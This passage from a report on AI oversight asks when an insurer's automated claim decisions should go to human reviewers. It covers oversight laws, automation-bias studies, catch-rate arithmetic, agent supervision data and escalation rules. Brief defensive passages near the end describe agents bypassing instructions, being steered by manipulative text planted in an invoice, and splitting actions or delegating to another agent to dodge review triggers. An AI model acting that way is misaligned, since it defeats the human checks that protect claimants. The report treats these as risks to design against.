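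| AI Act, Article 14 | Use of a high-risk system | While the system is in use | Understand, disregard, reverse or stop it | Uses outside the high-risk lists | From December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for products |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on a listed high-risk system, with a claimed harm | Afterwards, on request | Nothing specified; the organisation must explain | Critical infrastructure; cases where other EU law gives the right | Depends on the high-risk rules |
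| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Usually afterwards, on request | Intervene and reconsider | Stricter limits for sensitive data | In force since February 2026 |
| Canada's directive | Impact at Level III or IV | Before | Take the final decision | Private bodies and agents of Parliament | In force; amended June 2025 |
| California's privacy rules | Software replaces a person in a listed significant decision | Before, if the person opts out; afterwards, if the business offers an appeal | Interpret the output, review other information and change the decision | Human appeal; some hiring, admissions and work tools | Compliance due by January 2027 |
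| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based solely or primarily on software | Before | Investigate independently and corroborate the output | Decisions not based primarily on software | Sent to the governor in September 2026; from July 2027 if signed |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Software materially influences a consequential decision | As a reviewer, under the consumer's rights | Review the decision | Decisions outside the covered areas | From January 2027, unless the courts delay it |
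| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a high-impact federal decision | During use, and afterwards on appeal | Oversee, intervene and review | Waivers and limited pilots | In force for federal agencies |

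## Whether human review corrects the decision

Many of these laws call for a reviewer with the competence and authority to change a decision, but a reviewer with both can still approve a wrong refusal. All three criteria assume that reviewers improve the decisions they receive, and the insurer's figures assume that its reviewers are right 97% of the time.

### Twelve assumptions about oversight

The EDPS paper lists twelve common assumptions about human oversight that can be false. Two are about the technology, seven are about how people and systems work together, and three are about how people behave.

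| Assumption | What can happen instead |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for | A self-driving car reaches a road with no markings |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | It carries on, because nobody built a handover |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | The person accepts suggestions with too little scrutiny |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | The person approves whatever the system proposes |
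| The person has the authority to decide | Staff fear the blame if they overrule a system that was right |
| People and machines together do better | Slow people hold up the software, and rigid software hampers their judgement |
| The person has the means to override | The screen offers no quick or clear way to do it |
| Explanations improve oversight | A simple explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing |
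| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Subtle errors get past even trained staff |
| The person knows what to do | Nobody has told them when to step in |
| The person is able to do it | Their attention has lapsed, or they have too little time |
| The person's intentions fit the role | Managers reward speed |

Several of these assumptions failed at once in Poland. From 2014 to 2019, its job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

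Under Robodebt, staff were also formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but their targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many processed them without a proper review.

### What radiologists did with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong, according to HealthITAnalytics.

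The first two columns below come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. The last column combines them for a set of 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
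| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, by about one percentage point, and even they gave the wrong rating in most cases where the suggestion was wrong. The size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals, where doctors would soon stop trusting a system that was wrong on 30% of scans.

The experiment shows that a single figure for reviewer accuracy, such as the insurer's 97%, hides two different abilities. Let g be the share of right proposals that a reviewer confirms, and d the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches. With c as the cost of a review and L the cost of an error, escalating is worthwhile when:

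p < (d − c/L) / (1 − g + d)

If the insurer's reviewers confirm 99% of right refusals and catch 70% of wrong ones, the threshold is 92%, the same as before. If they catch only 40% of wrong ones, it falls to 85%. Yet on claims that the software gets right 92% of the time, the reviewers' overall accuracy falls only from 97% to 94%. A manager who watched overall accuracy could easily miss that reviewers were letting through twice as many wrong refusals.

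### What a 95% agreement rate shows

Spain's VioGén system recommends a risk level to the police in domestic violence cases. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This figure alone doesn't show whether officers approved the recommendations automatically, because officers who checked every case carefully would also agree 95% of the time if the system was right that often.

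Suppose the insurer's software proposes 1,000 decisions, each either to pay or to refuse, and 50 are wrong. If its reviewers overrule 50 decisions, they agree with the software 95% of the time, whichever 50 they choose. But the number of errors left could range from zero, if they overrule exactly the wrong decisions, to 100, if they overrule only right ones.

If the software's error rate is e and reviewers overrule a share o of its proposals, the error rate after review lies between the difference of e and o and their sum. If both are 5%, the final error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. If the software were wrong 20% of the time and reviewers still overruled only 5% of its proposals, at least 15% of the final decisions would be wrong. High agreement is therefore evidence of poor review only when the organisation knows that the software is wrong more often than reviewers overrule it.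 The 95% figure for VioGén does not show, on its own, whether reviewers correct the software's errors.

An organisation can learn more by having reviewers judge a sample of cases before they see the software's proposal, then counting how often they change their minds and how often the change was right. It can also plant cases with known errors. Airport security does this through threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray scans and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them.

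If the insurer planted 200 wrong refusals in a year and its reviewers caught 120, it could estimate d at about 60%, give or take seven percentage points. It would need to remove the planted cases before sending any letters.

### Evidence from experiments

Research before 2025 was discouraging. Green (2022) reviewed about forty policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies also lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. He proposed instead that agencies justify an algorithm, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it.

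Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. But where people alone were better than the AI, adding the AI tended to help. This supports sending reviewers only the kinds of case that they judge better than the software does.

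The EDPS paper describes a 2025 study in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An insurer therefore can't rely on reviewers to correct a biased system, especially if the bias saves the company money.

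*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging an AI system that they knew was right most of the time. It concludes that giving such people meaningful help is difficult. The insurer's reviewers are in the same position, since most of the refusals they see are right.

A legal study had a more encouraging result. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can give a default judgment, but someone should first check that the claimant's documents support the claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps people make these checks and cites the evidence. Compared with people working alone, reviewers using the tool were 6.0% more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each check. These figures don't show whether reviewers with the tool also did better than the software alone.

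Most of this evidence comes from short, artificial tasks. A participant who checks 40 cases in an afternoon may behave very differently from an employee who checks 40 a day for a year. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise AI agents, describes a disconnect between research on oversight and how people practise it.

### Volume, alert fatigue and the escalation rule

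*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people decide. Only 51 (19%) dealt with the possibility that people change as they get used to the algorithm.

They treat its overall effect as the sum of an immediate effect, when someone first receives the help, and a habituation effect, which builds up with use. If help with reading claims raises reviewers' accuracy by four percentage points in the first week, but habituation then lowers it by six, the overall effect is a loss of two points, although a one-week trial would show a gain of four.

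Wang and Baiocchi also define a "skilling effect", the change in how well people decide once the help is taken away. If an insurer's reviewers had forgotten how to read a plumber's report, the insurer would discover this only when the software failed.

They warn against a common trial design that shows the same person the algorithm's advice on some cases and hides it on others. Experience with the advice can change how the person judges the cases without it, which distorts the comparison. They propose assigning the advice by person instead of by case, and having some people start or stop using it at different times.

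Habituation can take the form of growing automation bias or of alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because they receive too many. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary-care clinicians in the United States were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warns of "approval fatigue".

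Fatigued clinicians ignore the computer and fatigued users of a coding agent agree with it, but both groups are taking the quickest way to clear the message. At the insurer, the quickest response to a proposed refusal is to confirm it.

Staying vigilant is even harder when errors are rare. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops whose organisers told participants that AI systems are used only if they are very good at their task, which makes their errors hard to detect. If the insurer's software is right in 98% of its refusals, a reviewer sees an average of 49 correct refusals for each wrong one.

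Adding cases to the queue can therefore reduce the number of errors that reviewers catch. Take the insurer's 10,000 uncertain claims, of which the software gets 2,000 wrong. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors find 1,400. A cautious manager then raises the threshold, which adds 20,000 claims, of which the software gets 99% right. The queue now contains 2,200 errors, but with three times as many claims to review, reviewers catch only 40% of them, or 880. The insurer's review bill has risen from £200,000 to £600,000, and it corrects 520 fewer errors. The change would have corrected more errors only if the catch rate had stayed above 64%.

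These catch rates are invented, but they show why the insurer can't set its threshold once and then hire enough reviewers to handle the cases it sends them. A higher threshold sends more cases to review, the extra volume can lower d, and a lower d calls for a lower threshold. The insurer should raise the threshold in small steps and use planted errors to check the catch rate after each step.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which cases reach the reviewers, and not simply on appointing competent people. Its experiment examined how a system selected cases for review but did not test the reviewers.

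### What the person is there to do

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the theory of computation to classify human involvement by how far a person's answers can change the result. They treat the person as an "oracle", a source of answers that a program can consult as it runs, and distinguish three arrangements:

- In trivial monitoring, the person can stop the process but can't otherwise change its result.
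- In endpoint action, the software does its work and then asks one question, and the person's answer becomes the result.
- In involved interaction, the software and the person go back and forth, and more than one of the person's answers can affect the result.

Their example is a route planner, which can offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver from the start. An insurer's reviewer who can only confirm or block a refusal is doing trivial monitoring. If the reviewer can choose between refusal, part payment and full payment, the review is endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the reviewer might ask for a new plumber's report, have the software reassess the claim and then question the result.

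Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the most potential for safety, because the person can influence more of the process and see more of how it works. Trivial monitoring leaves people especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage to stop the system. But in involved interaction, the more often the person and the software exchange answers, the harder it is to say who was responsible for the outcome.

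The argument concerns what an arrangement makes possible, so an organisation still has to test what its own staff achieve. People also tire, unlike a mathematical oracle. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge the practical limits, noting that 20 yes-or-no questions are manageable but a single list of every combination of answers would have more than a million entries.

Human review can also fail for reasons other than the reviewer. Chiodo and colleagues group the causes into faults in the machine, the workflow, the human-machine interface or the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Retraining the reviewer would do little to fix a workflow that allows 90 seconds for each claim.

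Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) make a related argument about law in *Humans in the Loop*. They say policymakers fall into a "MABA-MABA trap" when they see a weakness in software and add a person to fix it without considering how the two will work together. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

They also complain that policymakers rarely say what the person is for, and identify nine possible roles. A person may correct errors, act as a backup in an emergency, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, or take responsibility. The person may also stand in for human values or show that someone has acted, slow the process down, keep a job in human hands, or help users deal with the system.

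These roles need different tests. If the insurer holds several hundred burst-pipe refusals because it can't predict their effects, the reviewer is there partly to slow the process down, and the hold may succeed even if the reviewer changes none of them. If a customer is owed reasons, the test is whether the reviewer gave an honest answer that the customer could dispute. Experiments on accuracy provide little evidence about either role, so their poor results count most heavily against review meant to correct errors.

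Even poor review may help with that purpose. The 93% error rate in Michigan's unemployment fraud system was for cases that no person had reviewed. Crootof and colleagues report that 44% of the findings were wrong when a person had reviewed them, which is still a very bad rate of false accusation. Staff may have reviewed different kinds of case, so the difference doesn't prove that review halved the error rate.

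### How users supervise AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides better evidence about everyday supervision. The company analysed its records of Claude Code sessions, along with about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models.

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops, and typically lasts 45 seconds.

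Anthropic infers that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the data. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Not every interruption is a safety check. 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

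The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic notes that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments, so these figures don't show how often it failed to stop when it should have.

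In the sample of customers' agents, 73% of actions appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This low share suggests that a person could approve every irreversible action without approving everything else, though that would still mean 8,000 approvals per million actions. If an agent took 50 actions on each task, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of tasks would include at least one irreversible action.

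All these data come from Anthropic, date from late 2025 and early 2026, and were classified by its own model. Anthropic found that the model sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share is probably below 73%. The company also couldn't always tell real actions from tests.

Nearly half of the actions taken by the customers' agents were in software engineering, where people can often test a result before using it, but an insurer can't test a refusal this way. Anthropic recommends that regulators not require approval of every action. This fits the evidence on fatigue, but it also benefits Anthropic, which sells agents.

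### What to hand over

A good handover can't make a careless reviewer careful, but it can remove many of the reasons why careful ones fail. For the burst-pipe claim, the reviewer might receive this:

- Reason for the hold: the customer and the plumber give different dates for the start of the leak.
- Evidence: the relevant lines of the plumber's report, the customer's photographs and a recording of the first call.
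- Options: pay in full, pay part, refuse, or ask the plumber to explain the date.
- Time: half an hour to work on the file, and two working days to answer.
- Authority: the reviewer can order payment of up to £15,000 without a manager's consent.
- If nobody answers: the insurer sends no refusal, pays for emergency drying and passes the file to a named manager.

The reason given for the hold should describe the doubt without recommending an answer. Where time allows, the reviewer should record a first judgement before seeing the software's proposal, as the EDPS paper suggests. This takes longer than checking a proposal, but the insurer could reserve it for refusals where an error would do serious harm.

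Evidence that the reviewer can check is safer than a persuasive summary. The EDPS paper describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of software. When the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. The default-judgment tool, by contrast, helped reviewers by citing the evidence. The two tasks were very different, but it seems sensible to show the insurer's reviewer the line in the plumber's report that gives the date, along with any evidence that contradicts it.

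The reviewer needs options beyond those the software proposed, and the reviewer's answer should explain what was wrong. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which audits AI systems that diagnose patients step by step, compares a bare rejection with a correction that states the problem, the right action, the reason and acceptable next steps. It examines whether the correction repairs the error and what the system does afterwards. If the insurer's software receives only a rejection of its refusal, it might propose another refusal for an equally bad reason.

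Time and authority depend on how managers treat reviewers. At £40 an hour, the insurer's £20 pays for half an hour, but a target of ten files an hour would leave only six minutes for each file. Reviewers also need to know that nobody will punish them for overriding the software in good faith. The insurer should judge them on whether they catch planted errors and on the quality of their reasons, never on how many files they close or how often they agree with the software.

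For the most serious refusals, the insurer could ask two people to decide separately. If each catches 60% of errors independently, the two together will catch 84%. Most of that benefit disappears if the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and defers to it.

Everyone must also know who has control. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship and ten sailors died. Crootof and colleagues explain that crew members had transferred steering between stations without realising it, partly because the notice showing which station had control was in very small type. The Navy blamed the captain and charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to build a modified version of the same navigation system and install it on its destroyers over the next decade. Similarly, an insurer will probably see the same mistake again if it blames a reviewer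 for missing one bad refusal without asking how many files were in the queue or what the screen showed.

Finally, the organisation has to decide what happens if the reviewer never replies. If the software sends the refusal when time runs out, the insurer is most likely to lose human review on its busiest days, when reviewers are overloaded. Claude Code ends the run if the agent's actions are repeatedly blocked and there is no user to ask. That is a sensible default for a program that might delete files, but closing an insurance claim in the same way would leave the householder without a decision on the water-damaged kitchen.

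The default should be whichever action does the least permanent harm, even if it costs the insurer some money. Paying for drying after two days meets that test, but paying the whole claim automatically could reward people who submit false claims when the queue is long. The insurer should also count every case that reaches the default, because a rising number means its reviewers can no longer keep up.

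## Combining the three criteria in one rule

The insurer's reviewers can read only so many files a day, and each of the three criteria adds to their queue. The criteria can also conflict on the same claim. The insurer therefore needs a single rule that sets the order of the checks and resolves conflicts between them.

### A cost, a limit and a condition

One way to combine the criteria is to price each one and add up the prices. This works for reputation because when the insurer accepts a 10% chance of a scandal to save £1.8 million a year, it is risking mainly its own money.

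Pricing works less well for effects that nobody has modelled, because the insurer has to estimate a probability to set a price. It can instead limit how many people a decision reaches and how much of the decision is irreversible, so that any unexpected harm stays small. The drug company MSD similarly restricts the AI agents that come with software it buys, according to an IMDA case study. The vendors have tested these agents on their own platforms, but perhaps not on actions that involve other systems, so MSD confines each agent to its own platform by default.

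The loss of appeal is a difficult criterion because the insurer keeps the money it saves by not hearing an objection, while the householder goes without a kitchen. The insurer should therefore have to give reasons for a refusal and provide a working appeal before it counts what automation saves.

Supporters of a single scale can reasonably reply that an insurer willing to spend £20 on hearing an appeal, but never £20,000, has already put a price on appeals. It would choose more consistently if it admitted this. Money spent on hopeless objections to small refusals could also pay for more careful review of large refusals. The Supreme Court's balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* likewise includes the cost of a procedure.

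In the earlier example of 10,000 refusals, the value of hearing appeals depends heavily on whose losses count. Hearing appeals cost £11,400 and left 63 fewer customers with a wrong decision. If each wrong refusal costs the insurer £400, appeals save it £25,200, which is more than they cost. If each costs the insurer only £100, because few customers complain, the saving is £6,300 and the insurer would do better to stop hearing appeals. If the insurer also counts a £5,000 loss to each householder, the benefit is more than £315,000.

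A single scale that includes the householder's losses therefore usually gives the same answer as the condition. They differ when errors are rare and small. Suppose only 5 of the 10,000 refusals are wrong, and each costs a customer £200. If people appeal at the same rates as before, the insurer spends about £10,000 on 500 appeals, only two of which come from wrongly refused customers, who lost £400 in total. On a single scale, the insurer would abolish the appeal. Under the condition it must keep one, because cost should affect only how elaborate an appeal is, not whether it exists. The insurer could still use software to recheck the facts and send only the remaining disputes to a person.

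A single scale does worse on unmodelled effects. Suppose a new fraud rule might permanently cost customers £2 million, and holding it for two weeks of checks costs £5,000. If the checks would reveal the problem, the hold is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 0.25%. A manager who estimates that chance at 0.1% will launch the rule and one who estimates it at 1% will hold it, but no past record shows which estimate is right.

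A limit of 500 claims before somebody checks the results is arbitrary too, but an auditor can see whether the insurer kept to it. If the harm grows in proportion to the number of claims, the limit also reduces a £2 million loss across 100,000 claims to £10,000.

### The rule in six steps

The insurer's system applies these checks before a decision takes effect:

1. **Law.** If a law requires a person to decide the case, pass it to one.
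2. **Explanation and appeal.** If the decision goes against someone, check that it comes with a reason they can answer, and that an appeal could change it before serious harm is done. If either is missing, a person decides first.
3. **Reach and reversibility.** If the decision exceeds a fixed limit on either, and nobody has simulated its effects, hold it for the manager responsible.
4. **Reputation.** If the decision belongs to a class in which review would prevent more reputational loss than it costs, pass it to a reviewer.
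5. **Confidence.** If the software's chance of being right is below the threshold, pass the decision to a reviewer.
6. **Release.** Otherwise let the decision take effect, and add a random share of such decisions to an audit.

The insurer weighs savings only at steps 4 and 5, so a large saving can't override the earlier checks. The system should run the remaining checks even after one fails, because a reviewer needs to know if a badly explained refusal is also one of 300 from the same cold week. The order of the checks determines who receives the case and which reason has priority. Every hold needs a deadline and an interim measure, such as paying for emergency drying.

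### Three cases

**A small refusal with a working appeal.** A customer claims £150 for a phone screen that cracked at work. The policy covers accidental damage only at home, so the software proposes a refusal, with 98% confidence. British law lets the insurer automate this decision if the customer can reach a person afterwards. The refusal letter gives the reason and includes a reply slip. A reviewer with the power to order payment replies within a week.

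The refusal affects one person, the insurer can reverse it with a bank transfer, and a newspaper is unlikely to take an interest. The software's confidence is above the insurer's 92% threshold, so it sends the letter. Step 2 would stop the refusal if the only reason the software could give were that the claim "does not meet the policy terms".

Suppose the insurer also sells health cover. Its software proposes, with 99% confidence, to stop paying on Friday for the hospital treatment of a patient recovering from a stroke. An appeal takes ten days, and the patient would lose the treatment in the meantime. Step 2 therefore stops the refusal, and a doctor working for the insurer has to decide before Friday. If no doctor answers in time, the insurer keeps paying.

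The confidence threshold alone would have released this refusal. Suppose doctors review 1,000 refusals like this one, 10 of them wrong. If they catch 70% of the wrong refusals and confirm 99% of the right ones, three patients wrongly lose treatment instead of ten, and the insurer pays for about ten stays that it could have ended. Total errors rise from 10 to about 13, but paying for ten extra stays harms the insurer less than going without treatment would harm seven patients. A single scale would also favour review here if it weighted the two kinds of error separately, which the simple threshold does not do.

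The insurer's fraud team has finished a rule that refuses any claim whose repair invoice shares a bank account with an earlier suspicious claim, and wants to apply it to all claims from midnight. Each refusal would come with a reason and an appeal, and none would look unusual on its own. Step 3 stops the rule itself, because it would apply to every claimant and nobody has tested it.

The manager responsible can run the new rule alongside the old ones for two weeks without acting on its results, to see how many claims it would refuse and let staff check a sample. If the rule would stop £1,000 of fraud a day, this delay costs £14,000. The test can't show how repairers will respond, so the manager should then try the rule in one region.

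The insurer could adopt a limited version of the new rule, such as one that sends suspicious claims to investigators without refusing them. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, favours narrowing what a system can do and interrupting it directly only when the consequences are immediate or irreversible.

The insurer needs a way to stop its fraud rule automatically after launch. According to *Singapore's Rulebook for Agentic Finance* (2026), an essay by the AI consultant Tarry Singh, the Singaporean bank DBS withdraws a model if a live measurement crosses a set threshold, then reruns it in a test environment. The insurer could withdraw its rule on any day when the rule refuses twice as many claims as it did in the trial.

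### When the criteria conflict

An elderly customer's boiler fails in January. The software proposes to pay £2,000 for a new one, with 88% confidence. Step 4 sends the payment to a reviewer because cold-weather claims from older customers attract publicity. Step 5 also sends it to a reviewer, and the queue for review is three days long.

For the customer, the hold is a three-day refusal that cannot be appealed before the harm occurs, so step 2 also applies to the hold and takes priority. The insurer should pay now and review the claim afterwards.

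Paying at once has a 12% chance of losing £2,000, or £240 on average. A perfect review costs £20, so waiting saves the insurer £220 on average. But there is an 88% chance that the customer is entitled to the boiler, so waiting is worthwhile only if three days without heating would do such a customer less than £250 of harm. The harm is probably greater for an elderly person in January. In general, a payment that helps someone shouldn't wait for review unless it exceeds the limits at step 3.

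Explaining refusals can also make downstream effects harder to control. If the insurer tells refused customers that their invoices lacked the words "sudden failure", repairers will start to add those words. The insurer can avoid much of this by explaining the facts behind a refusal, such as a plumber's report that dates the leak to March, without revealing how the software scores wording. If the missing phrase was the only reason, the insurer has no good ground for the refusal and should withdraw the rule instead of hiding it.

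### How many reviews the rule creates

Suppose the reputational trigger fires on 3% of the insurer's decisions, the limits on reach and reversibility on 2%, and the check on explanation and appeal on 4%. If the triggers are independent, about 91.3% of decisions pass all three (0.97 × 0.98 × 0.96). The triggers stop the other 8.7%, which means about 8,740 reviews a year.

At 20 minutes each, these reviews take 2,900 hours, enough work for two people who each spend 1,500 hours a year on files. At £20 each, they cost about £175,000 of the £2 million that automation saves. The number of reviews could range from 4,000, if the triggers always fired on the same decisions, to 9,000, if they never overlapped.

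The number of stopped decisions rises quickly as the triggers widen. If the reputational trigger covers all the exposed claims in the earlier example, a tenth of all claims, and the confidence threshold independently catches a tenth, the rule stops 23.8% of decisions. Reviewing them takes about 7,900 hours and more than five people.

Some days will also be much busier than the annual average. The 8,740 reviews come to 35 per working day, or about 12 hours of work. If a freeze adds 300 refusals in one morning, reviewing them will take 100 hours. Two reviewers who each spend six hours a day on files would need more than eight days to clear them, even if no other files arrived. Tired reviewers also catch fewer errors. The insurer should decide in advance which other staff it can borrow to help.

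Human review can become the main cost of running an AI agent. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate for one bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, and text processing made up 20% to 25%.

### Existing schemes compared

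Singapore's framework for AI agents, which IMDA last updated in June 2026, recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also lets users set their own limits.

The framework deals best with downstream effects. It recommends introducing agents gradually, and its risk factors include reversibility, access to outside systems and the complexity of the whole system. They do not include reputation. The framework advises organisations to give users enough information to hold the organisations accountable, and a Rajah & Tann Asia summary of the earlier edition mentions a contact point for problems. But the user of an agent may be a claims handler, and the householder also needs a way to object.

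One of IMDA's case studies describes a system of tiers in use at Dayos, a company that sells AI automation. When Dayos replaced its own IT helpdesk software with an agent, it first scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Example | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
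| 1 | 60% | Password reset | The agent, once the employee who asked confirms |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connection between systems | The agent, once an engineer approves its proposed fix |
| 3 | 10% | Security change | People only |

Dayos's question about whether review is realistic is a useful addition to the three criteria. But if a person can't review an important action properly, the agent should be barred from taking it, as in Dayos's Tier 3, rather than allowed to take it without review.

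Engineers are involved in 40% of Dayos's tickets. Reviewing the same share of the insurer's claims would mean 40,000 reviews a year, which would take over 13,000 hours. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it gives no error rates, so we can't tell whether involving engineers that often is too cautious.

In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published the paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with financial firms. SAFR places a checkpoint between an AI agent's decision and its execution. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the checkpoint first confirms which agent is acting and compares the proposed action with the institution's rulebook. It then denies the action, escalates it, executes it automatically or observes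 it, and records the choice in a log that reveals any tampering.

Fintech News Singapore lists settling insurance claims among SAFR's intended uses, and explains that the "observe" outcome lets an action proceed but marks it for monitoring. An insurer should therefore use "observe" only for decisions it can reverse.

SAFR provides a way to enforce triggers but leaves institutions to write most of them, so an insurer could include all three criteria in its rulebook or none of them. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* predicts that inspectors will ask about it anyway, because they came to ask about earlier voluntary frameworks from MAS.

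A shorter rule for AI agents escalates an action when confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost is too high. It is easy to program, but it would let through a £150 refusal made with high confidence, even if the customer was given no reason. Pan's list of factors in The Business Times is similar but adds the effect on the customer, which brings it closer to the criterion on explanation and appeal.

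| Scheme | Reputational cost | Unmodelled effects | Explanation and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Not a listed risk factor | Reversibility, outside access, complexity and gradual introduction | Information for users |
| Dayos's tiers | Not scored | Reversibility | Employees can reject the agent's answer to simple requests |
| SAFR | If the institution adds it | If the institution sets limits | Records that could support an appeal |
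| Low confidence, irreversibility or cost | Only if "cost" includes it | Irreversibility, but not reach | Absent |

### Who sets the thresholds

IMDA suggests that an organisation's leaders decide the escalation process and that product teams build and test the system. The accounting firm PwC Singapore divides responsibility for a system that drafts reports. A named owner is accountable for its use and human oversight, a risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and the staff who use it check and approve its drafts.

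The insurer's board should set the limits at step 3 and the standard for appeals, because these determine how much harm to other people the company will accept. Claims managers can set the confidence threshold from test results, but they should not estimate the risk of scandal if their budgets depend on the saving. Any manager should be able to tighten a trigger at once, but loosening one should require a written reason and a second signature.

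Thresholds also need regular review. Pan argues that banks should revisit them when agents take on new tasks, and collect evidence on whether each checkpoint catches serious problems or only adds delay. He accepts that a checkpoint may be needed for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene, as long as the bank can explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

### Why triggers should sit outside the model

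An organisation can write its triggers into the model's instructions, or build them into the system that carries out the model's decisions. IMDA prefers the second method where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction. If the insurer's agent followed its instructions 99% of the time, it would release about 87 of the 8,740 decisions that should be stopped each year.

The data company Terminal 3 enforces limits on its payroll agent from outside the agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an electronic authorisation that lists the records the agent may use and the largest total it may pay. Secure hardware blocks anything beyond those limits. The insurer could similarly authorise its software to refuse up to 60 claims a day, and any further refusal would be blocked, however persuasive the model's argument for it.

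Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Think Before You Act* for putting the rules inside the agent's reasoning. They compare such an agent to an employee who has absorbed the company's rules and thinks before acting, which they consider more reliable than obedience under surveillance. Before each consequential action, the agent checks four layers of rules, from those for the whole organisation to those for the particular situation, and then goes ahead, corrects itself or escalates. They report more consistent compliance from this design than from outside enforcement.

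But Bandara and colleagues also acknowledge that the same model can reach different conclusions on different runs, doesn't retain rules between sessions, and can be misled by text written to manipulate it. A dishonest claimant could put such text in an invoice. The insurer should therefore never let the agent cancel an escalation. It should still let the agent add them, because the agent's reasoning is useful for odd cases that no fixed rule covers.

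According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR allows either the agent to produce a record for checking before each action or a gateway to intercept the agent's commands to other systems. A gateway seems safer for the insurer, because it doesn't rely on the agent to report what it is about to do.

The outside system also needs a safe default. IMDA recommends blocking an action when nobody is available to approve it, or when the agent tries something that no approval policy covers. At the insurer, this would stop the refusal letter from being sent and leave the claim open.

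### How staff and software avoid a trigger

Claims handlers with heavy targets may find ways around a trigger. One might record a fraud refusal as "insufficient evidence", so that it no longer falls in a category that goes to a person. Another might split a £12,000 claim into building and contents, so that neither part reaches the £10,000 limit.

Software can produce the same result without intent to evade. An agent might carry out one large action as many small ones, or hand the task to a second agent with wider permissions. IMDA therefore advises that an agent's permissions should generally not be transferable.

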